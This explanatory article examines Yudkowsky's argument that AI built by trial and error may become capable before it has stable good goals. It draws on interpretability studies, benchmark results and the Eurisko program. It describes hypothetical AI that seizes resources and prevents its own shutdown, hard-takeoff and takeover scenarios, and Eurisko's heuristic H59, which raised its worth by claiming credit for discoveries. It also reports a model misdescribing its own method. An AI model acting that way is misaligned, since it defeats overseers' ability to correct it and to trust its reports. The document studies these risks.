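# Unfriendly AI from trial-and-error methods: whether human-level capability arrives before alignment

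## The argument in brief, and the terms it uses

In AI safety, an unfriendly AI is one whose goals lead to harm, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A long-standing argument about how such an AI might arise starts from how engineers work. They often get a machine to work by trying methods, keeping the ones that succeed and adding more, and they often do so well before anyone can explain why the result works. If AI researchers can reach human-level ability this way, a machine might begin to improve its own design before they know how to give it good goals. Most of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who developed it between 2001 and 2013. He helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

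*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI, the opposite of Unfriendly AI, as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns what a system does, and does not require it to feel friendship or have anything like a human mind. Researchers now more often speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people at large, want it to.

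### Four premises and a conclusion

1. People can reach human-level competence by accumulating methods that work, without a theory of why they work.
2. A system of this kind may start improving itself, at a threshold nobody can locate beforehand.
3. Specifying good values, and making them last while the system modifies itself, takes an understanding that the accumulation of methods does not supply.
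4. Once a takeoff has begun, nobody can add good goals in time.

Therefore the first system to take off would probably have goals that nobody chose.

Premise 1 describes the heuristic route, which builds capability by adding or selecting methods that work in practice, without a theory that predicts what the whole system will do. The principled route starts from a theory that explains why the system works and what goals it will keep. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* makes much the same distinction, between using neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to build dozens of components and then piecing them together, and starting from a formal model of perfect general intelligence and trying to approximate it. Real projects fall somewhere between the two routes. The philosopher Colin Allen, replying to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), pointed out that engineers always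 modify designs inherited from the past and always go through cycles of testing and refinement.

Yudkowsky (2006) used an example from computer science to explain why a theory matters even when a system works. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes even something as simple as multiplication. Chip makers can still produce reliable multipliers because they choose designs they can understand. Likewise, a civil engineer doesn't need to predict the strength of an arbitrary structure, only to design one bridge and show that it will bear 30 tons. Builders who accumulate methods until something works have given up that advantage. They can still test what they have built, and testing is very useful, but a test covers only the conditions in which it was run.

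Premise 2 concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability, driven largely by AI improving AI. A seed AI is a system designed to improve its own design, starting below or near human level. A hard takeoff is one too fast for people to correct. Yudkowsky had in mind weeks or hours, compared with months or years for a slow takeoff. He also thought it prudent to assume that a self-modifying system could begin open-ended growth before it had general intelligence. The threshold for such growth might then be well below human level, and builders could cross it without noticing. He called assumptions like these "conservative" in the engineer's sense, as when a bridge designer plans for ten times the expected traffic. Such assumptions are a reason to prepare for a hard takeoff but aren't evidence that one will happen, though he also considered a very fast takeoff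 the most likely course.

Under premise 2, the builders of a self-improving AI have no known numerical threshold to stay below, unlike Enrico Fermi when he started the first nuclear reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts that Fermi knew the relevant physics in advance. He raised the neutron multiplication factor to 100.06 percent, got the slow doubling he had predicted, and knew that roughly another 0.65 percent would have made the reaction far harder to stop.

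Premise 3 combines two problems, value specification and goal stability. Value specification means stating, or reliably pointing to, the goals a system ought to have. Getting the system to adopt those goals is a further task. Goal stability means that the system keeps the same goals while it or its successors are modified. Even a perfect solution to one problem would not solve the other, since a perfectly stable system, for example, could keep a bad goal forever.

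The case for treating stability as a hard problem in its own right rests on simple arithmetic, which Yudkowsky gave in a reply to Fox and Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's strategy. Suppose each self-modification has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals. After *n* modifications the goals survive with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Yudkowsky imagined a billion modifications. Even if *p* were one in a hundred million, the exponent would be −10, and the original goals would survive about once in 22,000 tries. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The calculation no longer applies if the system or its makers can detect and reverse a bad change, or if one sound design feature protects every later step. Yudkowsky concluded that designers have to find such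 a feature, and he did not believe that people satisfied with a rough chance of safety would ever think the problem through far enough to see this.

Premise 4 is about timing and depends on the assumption of a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky argued that in a hard takeoff the first version must contain no unrecoverable errors, because nobody can count on being able to shut it down. Fox and Sotala replied that a long, soft takeoff might let people use early heuristic systems to help work out how to make later ones safe. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) records that the statistician I. J. Good had suggested a bolder version in 1982. Since philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, Good proposed, one might first build an extremely intelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. Anyone who finds this proposal workable must either reject premise 4 or hold that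 the machine's answers will be trustworthy before anyone has made its goals trustworthy.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises either. Premise 1 is only that the heuristic route *can* reach human level, while the conclusion requires it to get there first. The conclusion also requires somebody to press ahead. In Yudkowsky's account, catastrophe comes from researchers who assemble working algorithms, do not understand the combined system, and nonetheless believe that it will be friendly. He wrote that ignorance alone is not deadly if you know that you don't know. Researchers who recognised their ignorance could hold back. So the argument has an unstated premise about human overconfidence, or perhaps about competition, which can push people forward even when they see the danger.

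Goals that nobody chose are not necessarily harmful, so the argument also needs a reason to expect harm. Yudkowsky's reason was that the range of possible minds is enormous. Human minds share a design because they share an evolutionary history, but any two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. On this view, there is no reason to expect an AI to care about people by default. The strength of this argument depends on how a system was made, since a process that draws heavily on human examples does not pick a mind at random from the whole range.

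### Giving answers and having goals

Premise 1 is only about competence. A system gives human-level answers on a task if its outputs are as good as a competent person's, regardless of how it produces them or what goals it has, if any.

Suppose a mathematician enters a conjecture into a theorem-proving program, which searches for an hour, prints a proof as good as a professional's, and stops. The program does not need to represent the world outside the problem, or to prefer a world in which the conjecture has a proof. If the search fails, it prints a failure message and stops. One could describe the program as "trying" to find a proof, but this adds little, because it searches over strings of symbols and never over courses of action.

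Suppose the program can now plan. It has a model of the world, including its own hardware, and it ranks courses of action by how likely they are to end with a proof. Acquiring more computers may rank above searching on the computers it has. The ranking does no harm while it stays on a screen, but it begins to have effects once the program is connected to the outside and can rent servers, write to people or run code elsewhere. If the program also keeps the same target from day to day instead of halting after each query, being switched off would end the project, so plans that prevent this rank higher too. None of these changes involves adding malice. Yudkowsky discussed the extreme version, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing material and wipes out humanity in the process.

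Once a system can plan, act and persist, what its target leaves out matters a great deal. Before then, the same omission is mostly harmless. This combination of abilities is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by goal-oriented cognition, in which a mind holds images of the desired and actual states of the world and chooses actions that it projects will lead from the actual state to the desired one. Very simple devices can steer the world without such images. A thermostat keeps a room near 73 degrees by switching on the cooling at 74 and the heating at 72, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. So a system can be very able without having goals, or be goal-directed with hardly any ability.

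Those who worry about unfriendly AI have sometimes accused others of skipping this step. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* preserves Yudkowsky's parody of a futurist who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of them. The futurist has gone from what a mind could do to what it will do without asking about motive. The same caution applies to the four premises. Evidence that machines produce human-level answers supports premise 1; it does not show that the machines have lasting goals, still less that they have bad ones. The remaining premises need systems that plan and act over time, and whether people will build those is a separate question from whether they can build good answerers. (There are obvious reasons to do so, since a machine that carries out a task is usually worth more than one that describes how.)

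### The comparative claim

People who accept the four premises often also say that a principled route would make a bad outcome less likely. That claim needs separate support. Let *h* be the chance of a bad outcome if a heuristic system takes off first, and *q* the chance if a principled one does. The four premises, if true, show that *h* is high, but they put no limit on *q*, so they don't show that *q* is lower than *h*.

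*q* might also be high. The theory could contain a mistake. Fox and Sotala noted that a proof of friendliness may be wrong, and that any working system will stray from the mathematics through real-world compromises. Or the theory could be sound but applied to the wrong goals. If someone has specified the goals badly, proving that the system will keep them through every modification is disastrous, because it rules out lucky drift that might have led to better ones. Allen made a more general point in his reply to Yudkowsky's chapter, that explicit, top-down designs and implicit, bottom-up ones are likely to fail in different ways. That difference alone doesn't show that top-down designs are better, though they may be.

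Even if *q* is lower than *h*, it does not follow that people should put their effort into the principled route, because that route might lose the race. Fox and Sotala illustrated this with made-up numbers, comparing a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a measure that is only 40% safe. Multiplying gives 10% for the theory and 16% for the stopgap. Yudkowsky objected that this was a caricature, since nobody at the institute was after perfect safety, and that the schemes people rated at 40% had in his judgement no chance of working. If the second 40% is replaced with zero, the stopgap is worth nothing, and even a small chance of a working theory beats it. The disagreement is therefore about the inputs. Settling it would require knowing how often stopgap measures fail, how often theories fail, and how likely each project is to finish first, and the four premises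 cover only part of that.

According to Fox and Sotala, people at the Singularity Institute expected friendliness research to produce design ideas that another team could also use to build AI in general. If so, work on the principled route might speed up the heuristic one, and the two chances could not be estimated separately.

### Where the argument arose

The idea of a takeoff predates the worry about heuristics. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems whose capabilities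 far surpass those of humanity as a whole.

Good was hopeful about it in 1965, and believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his theory of the brain would only partly explain, which is close to premise 1. As Muehlhauser documents, Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he added that switching off the power might not work as a safeguard, since the machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it. Good did not argue that the methods most likely to produce the machine would leave its makers unable to give it that aim.

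That argument took shape at the Singularity Institute, which began work in 2000 and published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), published in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. The chapter's 2006 draft compares the heuristic route to natural selection, which made human beings by keeping chance mutations that worked. Yudkowsky wrote in the draft that one way to a global catastrophe is for AI to arrive through a similar "accretion of working algorithms".

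The word "heuristic" has shifted in meaning since then. In older AI research it usually meant a rule of thumb that a programmer wrote by hand, like those in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. Fox and Sotala applied it more loosely to big, messy designs that combine many imperfect techniques. It is disputed whether the word also covers today's trained neural networks. One argument for including them is that they lack a theory. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky and Soares describe current systems as "grown, not crafted", because engineers run a fairly simple optimisation procedure over billions of numbers instead of designing what the numbers do. One can object that a single training procedure with a measurable objective is not much like a pile of separate tricks. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue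 could have fully explained the meaning of each number in it, which builders of trained networks cannot do for theirs. So if these networks belong on the heuristic route, the reason is somewhat different from the one that applies to hand-written rules.

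## How competence can arrive without a theory of it

Some of the sharpest objections to premise 1 come from Yudkowsky himself. His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes a world where people add sheep by instinct without knowing how they do it, much as real people recognise faces. Their engineers build calculators by having experts type in sums one at a time. These cover only numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. The leading experts think a calculator able to add as well as a twelve-year-old is at least a century away.

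Everyone in the parable proposes a way to speed this up. The engineers could store far more sums, build a machine that learns about numbers by watching apples, or build one that understands ordinary language and can collect sums from the Web. They could imitate evolution or wait for computers as powerful as the brain. They could also train a neural network, which would do arithmetic without its makers ever understanding how. Yudkowsky objected that people use all these plans to avoid asking what addition is. A real computer chip treats a number as an ordered string of 32 bits and applies the same rule to any pair, so it doesn't need a list of sums. People who lack the rule can only add patches, and Yudkowsky wrote that their clever ideas never work.

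AI researchers once devised dozens of special logics to handle ordinary inferences. For example, a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but less so once you hear that there was a small earthquake nearby. In his work on graphical models of probability, Judea Pearl then covered such cases with a single idea and explained why ordinary logic had been the wrong tool.

A year later Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to real proposals in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). The essay also appears, at page 344, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book that collects the arguments of Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues about how fast AI might take off. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

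1. run the best available neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain;
2. wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent;
3. program in a huge number of common-sense facts;
4. scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
5. evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

### If patching fails, why worry?

If trial and error gets nowhere without insight, projects that rely on it will stall and people with a theory will overtake them, so the approach is slow and not especially dangerous. But Yudkowsky also warned, in his chapter on global risk, that people might build AI by accumulating working algorithms, with catastrophic results.

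Yudkowsky conceded in the 2008 essay that brain duplication and evolution would both work eventually. Evolving an AI would be slow while computing is expensive, and might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets, but it would succeed, since natural selection made human minds with no insight. He also held that nobody could vouch for the result. When a man in the essay's opening dialogue says that people will have to find some way to build AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replies that even if they managed this, they could not predict any kind of good outcome.

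Premise 1 therefore depends on how much computation the search needs. The heuristic route reaches human level once people can run a large enough search, and in 2008 nobody had a good estimate of how large that was. One commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky had evolution's speed badly wrong, because sexual reproduction recombines whole genomes and so searches faster than mutation alone, by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky answered that he had gone by how long evolution took on Earth, not by a calculation.

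He made no such concession about neural networks. He did say that a belief in any of the five methods was "not necessarily false", so he didn't rule networks out, but a reader in 2008 would have concluded that they were unlikely to work.

### Training as a search

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its builders choose the layout of the calculation, a set of examples, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. A program then trains the network by gradient descent. At each step, it works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times.

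This recipe doesn't specify the procedure that the finished network will follow. Gradient descent resembles evolution in this respect, but it is far more efficient. A mutation has to happen before anyone can see whether it helps, while the slope of the loss gives a useful direction for changing all the weights at once.

Addition is a good test of what such a search can find, because people know how to add and can tell whether the network contains the method. Researchers have now run something close to the experiment mocked in the parable.

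### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. This is addition on a clock face, here with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 comes to 37 because 150 is 37 past a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest as a test.

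The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had in effect memorised a table, like the calculators in the parable. With further training, after roughly 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums it had not been trained on rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was doing. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that the number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa*. The first layer supplies the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*. The middle of the network combines them by identities familiar from school trigonometry:

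cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For each possible answer *c*, the last layer computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1, its highest value, when *c* is the right answer on the 113-hour clock.

A single frequency would leave very little room for error. With *k* = 1, the right answer to 100 + 50 scores 1 and the neighbouring wrong answer, 38, scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the results. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and 38 scores about −2, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

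A neat explanation of a neural network can easily be wrong, but few have passed tests as strict as this one did. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

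Weight decay, a common training technique, explains the switch from table to rotation. As well as reducing the loss, the training program shrank every weight by a tenth of a percent at each step. The rotation method gets the sums right with smaller weights than the memorised table needs, so the shrinking gradually favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea by treating training as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks of Nanda and colleagues never made the switch.

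The method the search finds isn't arbitrary, though nobody specifies it beforehand, and the builders' choices affect it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in a transformer, can learn modular addition by an algorithm that does not use these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a very different system, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

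### How language models add

Language models pick up some arithmetic by learning to continue text, rather than by training on tables of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with no extra training in arithmetic.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran a model on one sum and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran it on a different sum, pasted in the recorded activity of a single component, and checked whether the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the later layers, where the answer takes shape, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

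Most of these neurons turned out to follow rules of thumb. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the score of every answer in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or in a certain range. Several of these rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest, though no single rule determines the answer. The researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types like these, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

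They tested this by switching neurons off. Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other sums. They also predicted from a sum alone which neurons it would depend on. Silencing those lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number chosen at random.

The model got some sums wrong because its rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly too weak. The cause was not a shortage of rules, since these sums had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The researchers looked for rules that people would recognise, so they may have missed others. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

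The heuristic route, which is a way of building systems, can be confused with a bag of heuristics, which is something found inside a system. Knowing that builders relied on trial and error doesn't tell you whether the product will contain a bag of heuristics. The network that adds by rotation, for example, came from the same kind of training as the language models, and it contains a clean, exact method.

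Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Anthropic used a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers build a replacement model, in which parts that are easier to interpret replace some of the original ones and imitate their behaviour. They then trace the steps the replacement model takes to reach an answer.

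To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also found the "6 plus 9" component active in text that contained no sums. In one academic citation, the journal's founding year and the volume number determine the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the component does the adding and that the model reuses it outside arithmetic exercises.

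When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The tracing showed a different method. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. If that is right, builders who lack a theory of how their system works cannot get one just by asking it.

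Anthropic acknowledges that the technique captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tool rather than the model. It also says that a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

### What is left of the parable

*Artificial Addition* mocks a neural-network enthusiast who turned out to be right. Networks now do arithmetic by methods nobody designed, and any understanding people have of those methods came afterwards. The parable also mocks a plan to learn from the Web, which is close to how language models came about.

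Yudkowsky's parable was right in one respect: a table of stored sums can't replace a rule for adding, and the small transformer was useless on new sums while it relied on stored ones. But he was wrong to suppose that the builders had to know the rule first, because a search guided by a measurable error found it for them.

The search did depend on a supply of correct answers. The people in the parable had one too, since they could all count sheep. They could have generated thousands of examples and trained a network on them without ever learning what addition is. Builders on the heuristic route need to recognise success, which is often much easier than explaining it. This requirement also limits the route, because gradient descent can't train a system on a task where nobody can score the answers, even indirectly.

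Yudkowsky also compared AI to flight. He wrote in 2008 that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds magically fly, and that you need a concept of lift. That is true of someone who knows so little, but inventors usually know something useful without having a theory. The Montgolfier brothers had seen things rise over a fire, and in 1783 they sent people up in a balloon while believing that smoke held it up.

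A deeper disagreement is whether intelligence resembles addition at all. Robin Hanson, the economist on the other side of the 2008 debate, replied to the essay that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact insight exists and whether anyone will find it soon are separate questions. The bag of heuristics can't settle the point in Hanson's favour, because addition has a short rule and the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied did addition mostly without it. Their success at other tasks is therefore weak evidence that those tasks have no short rule.

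So the two essays were poor forecasts of how AI would arrive, but their warning still holds, because Yudkowsky feared that people would succeed in building AI without understanding it.

### Capability in late 2026

Adding two-digit numbers falls far short of general human-level competence. A better measure is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems.

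When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, or 6.25% according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page opened that day. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, or six problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and its successor GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% for the model of that name. The technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), put the figure at 97.6% and reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

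The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one of them in the automatic grader. A much larger revision in June left 43 problems in Tier 4. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and so not an ideal source, reports that 135 problems were corrected and twelve removed across the whole benchmark. It also reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed much the same, as one would expect if the old version had marked some right answers wrong. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore reflects a better test, but the corrections can't account for most of it, since scores had already reached 38% on the old set.

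OpenAI's models might also have memorised some answers, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 set, along with their solutions. If so, the models should have done worse on the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on them, solving 55% compared with 25% of the 28, though the numbers are so small that Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. In one case the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch's rules allow this, and the preprint would have helped a human mathematician too.

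These models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and in Epoch's GPT-5 Pro tests they could search the web and run code. The addition studies don't cover these abilities. Nikankin and colleagues studied a model that has to produce a result in a single step, and they suggested in 2024 that better mathematical ability might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Their bag of heuristics may still accurately describe single-step arithmetic, but it has proved a poor guide to how far systems built on language models could go in mathematics.

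Premise 1 looks secure for problems with checkable answers. Developers did not need to understand how these systems work to build them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do. High scores on FrontierMath are weaker evidence for the premise when the work is hard to grade.

### Is deep learning a heuristic method?

A critic can accept all this and still deny that it supports premise 1, by arguing that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, rests on a partial theory. As Nanda and colleagues recount, the loss of large language models falls smoothly as the models grow, even where performance on particular benchmarks jumps abruptly. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a company estimate a bigger model's loss before training it. Lenat had nothing comparable for Eurisko. Yudkowsky himself drew a similar distinction in the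 comments on his 2008 essay, where he praised statistical learning because its practitioners can often say, in an abstract sense, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, adds to the critic's case. People can study the results of training and use what they find, whereas evolution involved no such study. In a small-scale example of theory guiding construction, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the discovery that networks add by rotation and redesigns the network to rule out other solutions, with the aim of skipping the memorising phase.

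The two halves of this partial theory are not yet connected. Scaling laws predict the loss, but the loss can stay the same while the method behind it changes. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the small transformer shifted from the memorised table to rotation on the training sums, while its loss on both old and new sums stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues could see the change because they had already worked out the final method and knew what to measure. Even then, they had no general way to predict when accuracy would jump.

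Interpretability reveals a model's method slowly, and only after the model has learned it. The analysis of the small transformer took a lot of manual work, and its Fourier techniques are, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, specific to modular addition. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), itself an attempt at a theory, says it remains difficult to fully understand how language models do even modular addition. People mostly still have to run a large model to find out what it can do. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, pooled the results with those of other models, and guessed that the share of problems solved in repeated runs of all of them would level off below 70%. This was a sensible estimate for the models of the day, but it came from counting successes, and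 nobody could have derived it from what was known about training.

Deep learning still belongs on the heuristic route because this partial theory doesn't predict what the whole system will do, though it sits nearer to the middle than evolution or hand-written rules. But the critic is right that a trained network can still be studied after it becomes competent, so its builders can come to understand it later. If they do so before a takeoff, Premise 1 could be true and the argument's conclusion still false.

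## Programs that improve themselves by trial, and by proof

Premise 2 assumes that a program can improve its own design. A computer stores programs as data, so a program can read and change its own text. Most changes to working code make it worse, so a self-improving program needs a way to tell which changes to keep. It can try a change and measure how well the new version does, or it can make a change only after proving that the change will help. In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began building a program that works by trial. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, published a design that works by proof.

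### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat's Eurisko grew out of his earlier program AM, which explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to definitions. Each definition was a short test written in the programming language Lisp. For example, the test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" to get a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. It used hand-written heuristics to help choose which changes to try. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown argued that AM eventually reached its limit because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to make a program that could.

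*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores everything it knows in records called units, each with labelled fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for the categories it belongs to, its chance of hitting at short range, and its worth, a number from 0 to 1000. The gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 over dozens of simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make energy guns useless and fleets that relied on them lost. A separate score recorded how useful the unit had been to the program as a starting point for new ideas.

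A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for its conditions, its actions and its record of success. One heuristic can therefore examine and change another the same way it would a gun or a mathematical concept.

Eurisko keeps agendas, which are lists of tasks ranked by how good the reasons for doing them are. It selects a topic, takes the top task from that topic's agenda, and runs the relevant heuristics. It then records how long the work took and what came of it. If a task fails, Eurisko usually puts it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it succeed next time.

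In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic called for generalising anything with such a good record, so Eurisko added that task to an agenda. When the task came up, Eurisko found that H12's quick test for relevance joined its conditions with AND, and it made a variant that joined them with OR. The variant passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the full test that followed no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. These included rules against replacing AND with OR in a condition, generalising a quick relevance test, and changing the main connective in any slot. Most of the new heuristics were too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a modified version of the rule about relevance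 tests.

Lenat also stored the program's control loop, which selects topics and tasks, as units the program could edit. He had hoped for useful changes to the loop, but he reports that every attempt produced bugs.

### Two wins in a fleet contest

Eurisko became famous through a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player has an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. The design largely decides the battle. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet may have up to 100 ships, so nobody can search all the possibilities.

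Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to extract a rule from the differences between the two designs. At first the changes were random. Then Eurisko found patterns, such as that more ships and heavier armour were better, and used them to guide later changes. It also found a more general rule, that the best choice is usually nearly extreme but not quite. The process took 1,300 hours of computing, with each battle taking between two and thirty minutes.

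The fleet that Lenat entered in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most opponents brought about twenty huge ships. In a typical battle, the opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange and lost five. After two exchanges Eurisko had 70 ships left against 11, and after two more it had 46 against one. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's unusual advantages. Eurisko designed a fast, unarmoured fleet and won again in 1982. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write in a wiki entry on the program that the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the contest if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

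Lenat said that his program, Eurisko, found loopholes in the rules, and he did not claim it had learned naval strategy. For instance, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people on them, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Human players had mostly borrowed ideas from real warfare and never looked for such loopholes.

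Every twelve hours or so, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics that seemed wrong to him and raised the scores of ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". The percentages are only his impression, since he didn't test the program without his help. According to him, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time. So the wins show that automatic trial and error, with human help, can find designs that experienced people miss.

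### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it and couldn't see what was so good about it. He then watched it run and saw that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko kept whatever scored well, and a heuristic could score well either by being useful or by altering the records from which Eurisko calculated the score. H59 exploited this gap in Lenat's scoring, though nothing in it represented a wish to cheat. The same sort of search had produced the tournament fleet, which exploited gaps in the rules of a game, as Lenat wanted.

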